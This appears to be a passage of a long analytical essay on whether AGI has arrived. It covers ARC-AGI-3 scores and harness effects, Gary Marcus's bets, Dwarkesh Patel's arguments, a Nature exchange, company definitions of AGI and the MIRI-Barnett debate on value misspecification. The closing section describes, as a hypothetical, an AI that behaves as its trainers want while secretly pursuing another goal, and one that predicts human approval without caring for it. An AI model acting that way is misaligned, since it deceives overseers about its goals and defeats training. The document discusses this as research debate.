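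The team behind version 3 lists four abilities that its games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's 2019 definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. In his original formal scheme, every task comes with a scoring function that gives the learner feedback. Goal-setting may well be part of general intelligence, but Chollet added it later.

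The designers set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed it. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty for exceeding this baseline as quadratic, so an AI that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more toward the score. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch results of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for leading AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first means that people can solve every game and the second is an efficiency score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the same efficiency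 measure. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible, because anyone who plays clumsily or gives up early scores far below the baseline. Even with the lower human figure, the gap in March 2026 was enormous, at roughly 48 per cent to 0.26 per cent.

### The rise during 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 0.4 per cent. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. Bigio and Sanders then looked into Sol's low score and found two problems with ARC Prize's harness, the software around the model. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the game's history once the record grew too long. When they let Sol keep its reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it off, its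 score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

The low scores were therefore partly due to the harness, which made models forget their earlier reasoning, while people playing the games could remember theirs. Perception may also have differed, since models get each frame as text and people see a coloured picture. The designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on version 3. The paper's agent writes its own search programs in Python. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using about three-quarters as many actions on them as the human baseline.

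On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each from a different harness and both on games that are not public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

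| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Scores follow effort less consistently in the Standard column, where the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a few points in that column may not mean much.

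Astra isn't the only model to clear the games with help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it fits the other results.

### How people read the Astra result

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent to declare that the AGI era had begun. TNW objects that people compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, still a huge jump in a few weeks. TNW adds that an assembled system scored the 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the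 number improves. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6 per cent and its final one 99.99, which looks like a switch from the maximum-effort run to the best run. The choice of run hardly matters on this benchmark, because the worst of the six adapter runs scored 96.7.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for finding out whether Astra can learn new games as efficiently as people, because it supplies memory, which the human testers also had, and no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to manage under the Standard conditions. That may be reasonable, but ARC Prize didn't test people that way, so a low score there can't show that Astra lacks something the human testers had. Letting the model write and run its own code is different from giving it memory, because the human testers had nothing like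 it.

People might also look for a remaining gap in cost. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. All of the Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet mentioned computing and energy as alternative measures of efficiency in 2019, so a critic who raised cost now wouldn't be inventing a new criterion. But for version 3 ARC Prize chose to measure every kind of efficiency by the number of actions, and Astra won by that measure.

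ARC Prize's reaction is mostly a good example of how to concede a milestone. It says Astra matched and surpassed people on action efficiency and calls this a "material milestone". It admits that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and that this was wrong for the leading models. It also says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop says the evidence for AGI is lacking. ARC Prize had warned at launch that saturating version 3 wouldn't prove AGI, so these statements aren't a retreat.

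Its explanation of why the result falls short is less convincing. It says that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. This was equally true in March, when ARC Prize presented the low scores as a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt". If those scores were evidence of the gap, passing the games is evidence that it has closed, or at least narrowed a good deal.

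Chollet's 2019 exception is now relevant, since a machine has acquired new skills as efficiently as people across dozens of games it had not seen. It is still disputed whether dozens of grid games are a *broad range*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions whether everything we mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, though it accepts that doing so is a manifestation of intelligence.

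Some evidence suggests that the range isn't broad. TNW reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same score as the model it replaced. If Astra's leap on version 3 had reflected a leap in general ability, its index score would probably have risen too. But an index can miss real gains, and within days Artificial Analysis replaced that version of its index with one that used harder tasks.

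### When will the easy tasks run out?

Chollet has a standing criterion for when the series should end. In December 2024, when he reported o3's score on version 1, he wrote that we'll know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He stated this late for version 1, but before versions 2 and 3 were released.

The criterion has several strengths. It follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could satisfy it, and it doesn't depend on any single puzzle set. It also explains why replacing version 1 wasn't cheating, since anyone who holds this view is supposed to keep looking for tasks that AI fails. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper even calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

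But nobody can observe that something is impossible. Chollet's team can only report that they looked for easy tasks and found none, and they can always look for another year. Feyerabend's objection applies again here, because the criterion describes an end to the series but doesn't specify how much fruitless searching would be enough.

The search also makes the first scores nearly worthless as evidence of how far AI has to go. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design rule as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Designers who follow it will report a low AI score at launch as long as they can find such tasks, whether many remain or only a few unusual ones. How long each version lasts is more informative. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 about one, and version 3 less than six months if we accept the adapter result.

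The standard for what counts as "easy" can also loosen. People took about ten times as long on a version 2 task as on a version 1 task. The version 3 games were meant to take no more than about twenty minutes, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored below 50%. None of these tasks is very hard, but they have been getting harder for people too. If that continues, the series could go on indefinitely by moving towards tasks that only some people can do.

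TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for a new version every year up to version 5. This fixed schedule is hard to reconcile with a criterion that is supposed to end the series one day. ARC Prize has a separate reason to release new versions, because testing a company's model means sending the private puzzles to that company's servers, where they may leak. Examiners write new papers every year for the same reason and are not usually accused of moving the goalposts, but they try to keep the papers equally difficult.

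Version 4 hasn't appeared. In April, ARC Prize was looking for an engineer to lead it, according to onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026), and in November 2026 ARC Prize's testing policy still listed only three versions. Case and Danger describe version 4 as a test of open-ended innovation. After the Astra result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI).

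gus1365199 wrote before Astra that the arrival of version 4 wouldn't mean that Chollet had moved the goalposts. It is too early to say. ARC Prize argues that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation, which may be true of humanity, but most members of the public couldn't produce an innovation in a 90-minute session, and almost none could improve an AI system. If version 4 consists of tasks that untrained people find easy, Chollet is still doing what he said he would do. If it consists of tasks that they can't do, then by his own criterion the easy tasks may have run out, and ARC Prize should say so before it publishes the first low score.

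## Charges against skeptics and against those who say AGI has arrived

Chollet wrote down conditions for his own test, so anyone can compare them with what he did later. Few people in the argument over AGI have left such a clear record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest among the skeptics. He has been naming tasks since 2014 and has bet money on some of them, but critics still accuse him of moving the goalposts.

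### What Marcus asked for

Discussing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in a June 2014 radio interview (WGCU, 2014), Marcus called the Turing test "kind of a gullibility test" and said that people had mistaken an offhand suggestion of Turing's for the definition of intelligence. He had already proposed an alternative, a "comprehension challenge", on The New Yorker's blog. He repeated the wording three years later in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a program should "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions about its content". So when he dismissed the Turing test in 2026, after GPT-4.5 had passed it, he was repeating a view he had held for more than a decade before the pass.

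*Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) describes how to build such a test. Three strangers, a reader, a judge and a guesser, play a game about a story that only the reader and the judge have seen. In each round, either the reader or the guesser writes a question about the story, and both answer it. The judge sees the two answers without names and tries to pick the reader's. Everyone can see the earlier questions and answers, so the guesser gradually pieces the story together. Once the judge can no longer tell the two apart, the accumulated questions cover about as much of the story as reading it would, and they become the exam.

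Paritosh and Marcus wanted the test to use material such as a newly published spy thriller with no study notes online, so that a machine couldn't rely on other people's summaries. They found it "hard to imagine an adequate general AI" that lacked an average person's comprehension. They were treating comprehension as necessary for general AI, so a pass wouldn't have committed Marcus to saying that AGI had arrived.

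He made a stronger commitment in May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He complained that "AGI" was a vague term, gave his own definition, and turned it into five practical tasks. If AI could do at least three of them in 2029, Musk would win. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, report that other people's offers soon raised the stake to $500,000, but that Musk had not replied. By offering to pay out on three tasks, Marcus treated them as sufficient, at least for the purposes of the bet.

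| When | What Marcus asked for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Answers to questions about any television programme or YouTube video | To replace the Turing test |
| 2016 | An average person's comprehension of stories in any medium | To state a requirement for general AI |
| May 2022 | Intelligence that is "flexible and general", and as resourceful and reliable as a human's | To define AGI |
| May 2022 | Three of five tasks by 2029 | To settle a bet with Musk about AGI |
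| 2024 | Everything that the best humans can do, by the end of 2025 | To challenge Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any person |
| About the end of 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | To settle a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI |

### Can machines do the five tasks?

Some of the evidence consists of forecasts. In January 2025, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question page on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. This forecast doesn't show that AI has already achieved any of the tasks, and the case for each task differs.

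1. *Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives.* This is still open. A right answer about a famous film may come from reviews in the training data, so a fair trial needs a film that nobody has written about. In 2024 Marcus reworded the task so that the machine must also know when to laugh and give away no spoilers, which makes it a little harder.
2. *Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.* Leading models can take in a whole novel and discuss it, and Metaculus gave a pass before 2030 a 99 per cent chance. This is probably the nearest to done. The argument that remains is about the word "reliably", which Marcus included from the start.
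3. *Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.* Machines can't do this on the evidence from late 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers had to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. Marcus has kept the wording.
4. *Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.* Nobody has clearly shown this. In 2026 R&D World quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on a model that took an engineer's design document, built the system and improved it until it was what he wanted. But Brockman sells the model, and he gave no count of lines or bugs. Few human programmers could meet this standard either.
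5. *Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.* This looks close. Metaculus gave it 90 per cent before 2030, and Marcus himself accepts that models have solved some open problems in mathematics. "Arbitrary" is a severe condition, though, because published proofs often skip steps.

A judge in late 2026 could reasonably decide that machines have passed the novel task but question whether they have passed the film, code and proof tasks. Machines therefore haven't clearly passed three tasks, and the deadline is three years away.

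AI has come closer to doing a task from another of Marcus's lists. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, his 2024 challenge to Musk, he doubted that by the end of 2025 AI would master the basics of almost any new video game within a few minutes or hours. He was right about the date, since no leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was clearing nearly all of them with a harness that preserved its memory. Small grid games aren't "almost any" video game, but he can't deny that AI has made progress on the task.

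### Did his goalposts move?

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, from around the end of 2024, Marcus accuses others of moving their goalposts and says "mine have not". His definition of AGI supports him. He dates it to May 2023, but he had already used the same words a year earlier, in the 2022 letter.

There is no way to tell whether a system meets the definition as it stands, because nobody has agreed how reliable a machine must be for its reliability to be "comparable" to a human's. Marcus saw this in 2022 and added the tasks for that reason. If a system did three of them, he couldn't appeal to the definition instead without taking back his reason for adding them.

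He has since changed the terms of the Musk offer once, in June 2024, when he added that a single system must do the three tasks. He labelled this a later clarification, and in 2022 he had already explained that one or two tasks wouldn't be enough for "the general part" of AGI. No system was known to have done three tasks by then, so nobody lost anything by the change.

Marcus's bet with Brundage is a bigger step. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* raises the bar from three tasks in five to eight in ten and sets the deadline two years earlier. Metaculus forecasters expected AI to complete more than two of the original tasks before 2030, but gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning this bet. Marcus and Brundage say openly that the tasks come from two of Marcus's earlier essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans. In 2024 Marcus had himself separated what ordinary people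 do from what only some of the most skilled people manage, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books or making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A list that mixes the two is fine for a bet but a poor test of whether a machine has the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of helping to develop a definition of AGI, published at agidefinition.ai, and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks. The order is wrong, because the bet on those tasks is older than the definition, which came out in October 2025. But the complaint has substance if Marcus now answers claims of AGI with the ten tasks. He would then have replaced the 2022 standard with a harder one, and he would owe readers an explanation of why three in five is no longer enough.

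The terms of the bet are also weak evidence of Marcus's confidence. He pays $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses, and Brundage pays $20,000 if Marcus wins. The bet therefore favours Marcus as long as he thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that AI will fall short. Brundage needs to be more than 91 per cent sure that AI will succeed, which is a much bolder position. He would have more to explain if AI achieved only seven tasks than Marcus would if it achieved eight.

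Marcus's record is weaker on how much to revise his beliefs. In his 2017 Scientific American article, he presented the Winograd Schema Challenge as a place where language and common sense meet, and wrote that the knowledge it required was "far out of reach for machines". Two years later, a fine-tuned model scored 90 per cent on the standard set. In the 2022 letter, he showed a chart of what AI could and couldn't do, said he had been using it for about five years, and wrote that "the situation has scarcely changed". By then Davis and others had good evidence that the Winograd test was flawed, and Marcus was entitled to use it, but that evidence justified a small change of mind rather than none. He doesn't discuss the test in the letter.

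The forum post *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes Marcus as saying that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that reports suggested a "genuine advance". He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models, explicit representations that a program can manipulate by rules. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed these, so he didn't make up the explanation afterwards. But if AI now has what he said was missing, his main reason for thinking AGI is distant is weaker, and he should expect AI to master the remaining tasks sooner than he did before. He doesn't object to AGI in principle. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports him saying that large language models (LLMs) probably won't deliver the promised revolution but that AGI could.

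### Patel's defence of shifting

Patel accepts that people like him have moved the goalposts and argues that some of this is justified. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He had thought that a system with general understanding, reasoning, and the ability to learn from a few examples would be AGI, which he takes to mean something like a system that can completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Models acquired these abilities, but the jobs are still there, so he concludes that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realized.

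The argument is valid, and it is better than most because its conclusion can be tested separately. A skeptic who says "it passed, but it isn't AGI, so the test was bad" may have no evidence that it isn't AGI apart from having thought so before. Patel can point to the jobs as evidence. He described his 2020 beliefs in hindsight, not in a dated forecast, but there is little reason to doubt his account because it makes him look wrong.

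Patel also thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that the next lab prepares its slides differently, and that a human worker adapts while a model needs another round of training. He thinks the same gap shows when developers pay experts to build skills into models one by one, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn those skills themselves.

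Patel also applies the lesson to his own forecasts. He expects that by 2030 the labs will have made real progress on learning from experience, and that he will then say AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". Someone who has been wrong about three bottlenecks should expect to be wrong about a fourth. Patel could later fill in those letters with any requirement he likes, but his criterion of 95 per cent of jobs limits what he can add, as long as he doesn't change that too.

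The weak point is his evidence that the models fall short, which is mainly revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work, and he estimated that the labs' revenue was too low by a factor of 10,000. He dismisses as "cope" the reply that firms are slow to adopt technology. He argues that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy quickly, and that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person because it can read a company's files in minutes and every copy of a good one is equally good.

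This answers only part of the objection. Firms already know how to hire a person and who takes the blame for that person's mistakes, but they would have to work this out for a machine. Revenue can also understate or overstate capability. Patel expects fierce competition between the labs, which he says take turns in the lead every month or so. If several of them sold equally good AI workers, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, and the labs could replace a great deal of labour while earning a small part of the wages. Revenue can overstate capability if customers spend heavily on trials that replace nobody.

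Revenue has risen fast since Patel wrote. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), relied on one source, and Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), relied on unnamed ones. If both reports are roughly right, the two companies together are taking in about $135 billion a year. Patel had forecast hundreds of billions for the industry by 2030. The current total is still less than a hundredth of the wages he compares it with, so AGI in his sense hasn't arrived. But if low revenue was evidence against AGI in December 2025, rapid growth is some evidence for it. The growth also weakens his remark that models become more *useful* only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. He could avoid the problem by counting automated jobs directly, since his definition is about those.

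### The exchange in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI already exists. Their informal definition, quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They also argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads.

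Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. According to Erika Johnson's University of California account of the essay, the first is ordinary literacy and conversation, enough for a Turing test. The second includes gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude almost everybody.

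They answer most objections by asking whether people would pass the same test. When told that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They also argue that models can be intelligent even though they act only when prompted, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

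Daniel Story raised one of the deeper objections from philosophers on Daily Nous. He pointed out that the essay by Chen and colleagues defines AGI by what humans can do, but later calls the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias". If the range of human abilities sets the standard, leaving out physical abilities changes the standard partway through. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but they would need an argument for that beyond the charge of bias.

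Tim Maudlin objected to treating people and machines alike. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if he knows that many people have spent years making things that only look like fruit. Good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a person, because we know what else comes with them, but weaker evidence in a language model, because companies built it to produce good answers. This point about likelihood ratios is correct. Maudlin goes further and claims that no output alone could show intelligence, because a big enough table of stored answers would produce the same output. That is true in principle, but nobody could build such a table, so we learn little from it about how a real system answers new questions.

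Other critics attacked the framing. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which, unlike the first term, comes with expectations about jobs and power. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied with a short response in Nature and a longer version on Marcus's website, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that Chen and colleagues make their case only by redefining AGI.

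Some of their evidence is too old. They cite Eugene Goostman's success in 2014 as evidence against the Turing test, although Chen and colleagues have in mind GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. Their evidence that systems can reliably do only a small share of a job's tasks comes from two 2023 analyses. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but an economic forecast can't show what a model can do today.

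The skeptics' best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models kept giving confident answers, even when the testers had told them the evidence was uncertain. Chen and colleagues reply that humans make mistakes too, but that doesn't answer this objection, because people handled the same uncertainty better. The comparison would be worth repeating on current models, and a model that hedged as people do would remove the objection.

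Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that the meaning of AGI stayed broadly stable for years before anyone weakened it. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That ability is a matter of degree, so the definition sets no threshold for counting a system as AGI. Toner's list also shows that many definitions were in use. The charge of redefinition would be fair against someone who had held the older standard and dropped it, but nothing in the exchange shows that Chen or his colleagues had done so.

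### Who lowered the bar

Marcus makes a stronger case against companies, which profit from saying that AGI is near. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he says that OpenAI described AGI in February 2023 as systems "generally smarter than humans" and that there has been "mission creep ever since". His first example is the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. He objects that a company could meet it by replacing jobs one at a time with separate narrow systems. That is a fair criticism, but OpenAI published the charter in 2018, five years before the description it supposedly drifted from. The charter's definition isn't obviously easier to meet either, since a system could be smarter than most people and still be unable to do most of the work they are paid for.

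The reported profit definition is a better example. Marcus cites a report in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, and he remarks that the iPhone achieved AGI long ago by this standard. Profit suits a contract because accountants can check it. But a company that met the term couldn't honestly tell the public that it had built a general intelligence.

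Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, has lowered the bar for AGI further than anyone. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Apps sometimes become popular by luck, so if enough agents release enough of them, one agent may succeed without being more capable than the rest. Its success would therefore be weak evidence of general intelligence. On 6 September Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term, and Marcus reasonably complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

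Three days earlier, OpenAI had launched Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". That statement would be hard to disprove because it is about what people may reasonably feel.

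Brockman had been more specific a few months before, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and that it would arrive within a couple of years as a system that was still uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He could have shown at the launch how Astra measured up to that usable standard, but he pointed to ARC-AGI-3 instead. In the Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, and adds that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

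Not everyone who says AGI has arrived has changed their standard. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Marcus accused them of fitting the definition to whatever AI happened to do. But Agüera y Arcas holds the same view three years later. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he says that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. The first language models were general but not very good, while a calculator is superhuman but narrow. This use of the word is consistent, even if one rejects it, and it gives Astra no special importance.

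Musser reports that the meaning of "AGI" has shifted in both directions. People once redrew the line between machine and human to keep the two apart, and the leading labs are now trying to erase it. Meanwhile, Agüera y Arcas says, many people use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the people who popularized the term, found that Astra worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI means ordinary human ability, merely matching an expert at many tasks is no reason to withhold the label. So the charges may be justified both against those who now require genius and against those who settle for a popular app.

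### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, reject the question both sides are fighting over, which is whether AGI has arrived. They argue that AGI, unlike the first nuclear weapon, would not be unmistakable when it arrived and would not quickly change the world. However capable a system is, businesses will need many other innovations before it makes them more productive, and those spread only as fast as people and institutions can adopt them. They also think people who worry about catastrophe often confuse what a system can do with the power people give it.

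Their most useful argument is that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but any definition has to describe the system itself. The same system can have large or small effects depending on the setting, so nobody can tell on the day it is released whether it will transform anything, and calling it AGI can make sense only in retrospect. This would explain why definitions keep multiplying even if nobody is being dishonest.

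Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a company's declaration of AGI will have no implications for businesses or policymakers. Taken literally, that is wrong, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attaches consequences to such a declaration. But those consequences come from the contract, and the declaration doesn't change what the model can do.

Their view conflicts with Patel's. He treats missing economic effects as proof that the models lack abilities, while they expect the effects to be missing for years whatever the models can do. Comparing industries could help decide between the two views. Patel makes an exception for coding, where AI was already providing a lot of value. If institutions cause the delay, AI should spread quickly wherever a firm can adopt it without changing much else, including outside coding. If the models can't learn on the job, they should struggle even there when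 the work depends on knowing a particular company.

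## Charges against those who warn of AI catastrophe

Critics accuse skeptics of refusing to be impressed when an AI system succeeds, and people who warn of catastrophe of refusing to be reassured when a system behaves better than the warnings implied. The best-documented case of the second charge involves the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and whose president is Nate Soares. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong made the accusation, and Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answered in the comments, leaving a long signed record on both sides.

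### The wish and the broom

The *value identification problem* is the problem of specifying what humans value in a form that a machine could be directed to pursue. Yudkowsky illustrated this in a 2007 essay about wishes. In his example, your mother is in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true when something throws her out. You could add that she must survive, but then she might survive with terrible burns, so you would have to mention her health too. Yudkowsky argues that the full wish would be very long, because people value many things that don't reduce to one thing such as happiness.

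In a 2017 talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In Soares's version, Mickey has given the broom an objective that mentions the cauldron and leaves out everything else he cares about. A powerful machine with that objective would go to extreme lengths to make sure the cauldron was full. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI.

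### What Barnett did and didn't claim

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had treated two problems as hard. The first was writing down human values as an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was making a machine care about maximizing that function. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, made the first problem look easier because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when that differed from what they literally asked for. He argued that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask how good it was, and use the answers as the function. He concluded that MIRI should consider *alignment*, the task of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, somewhat easier than it had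 before.

Barnett did not claim that MIRI expected AI never to understand human values. He called that a straw man and later added a warning against this misreading at the top of the post. He also said that GPT-4 might not care about human values and that value identification wasn't completely solved. His argument relies on the difference between a machine that understands values and a function that people can use to look up the value of any outcome. A machine might understand what people want but lie about it or say nothing.

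A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and restated the point without the history. He said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong imagined an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, and that language models don't usually treat instructions that way.

### Predicting and preferring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to predict what a human would approve of. He distinguished what a system predicts from what it prefers. A con artist can predict exactly what will please you without wanting you to be pleased. He described the essay about wishes as one step in a longer argument. Because human values are complicated, he argued, a lot of detail has to get into the machine's *preferences*, which is harder and more dangerous than getting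 one simple thing in.

Barnett correctly answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But Yudkowsky's distinction is also relevant to what Barnett did claim, because a separate function that describes human values may not help much if the hard part is getting those values into a machine's preferences.

Bensinger argued that AI is likely to learn accurate predictions more easily than the right preferences. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because the bad reasoning behind them will cause mistakes in other subjects too. But a machine that doesn't care about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers control what they reward, so they can also penalise bad conduct in training. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose real goal is to calculate digits of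 pi, and which believes that doing what its trainers want will help it do so. It would earn the same rewards as an AI that shared the trainers' goal, so the trainers couldn't tell the two apart by their behaviour in training.

Soares said Barnett had misread him. He said "picking something worth optimizing for" was less than 20 per cent of the problem, and most of the rest was being able to point a powerful AI at any chosen goal. He also denied that GPT-4 had shown the relevant skill. He said it may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but the hard part is naming something that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. Soares thinks ordinary people can't do that directly either, so a model that judges as well as an ordinary person hasn't solved it.

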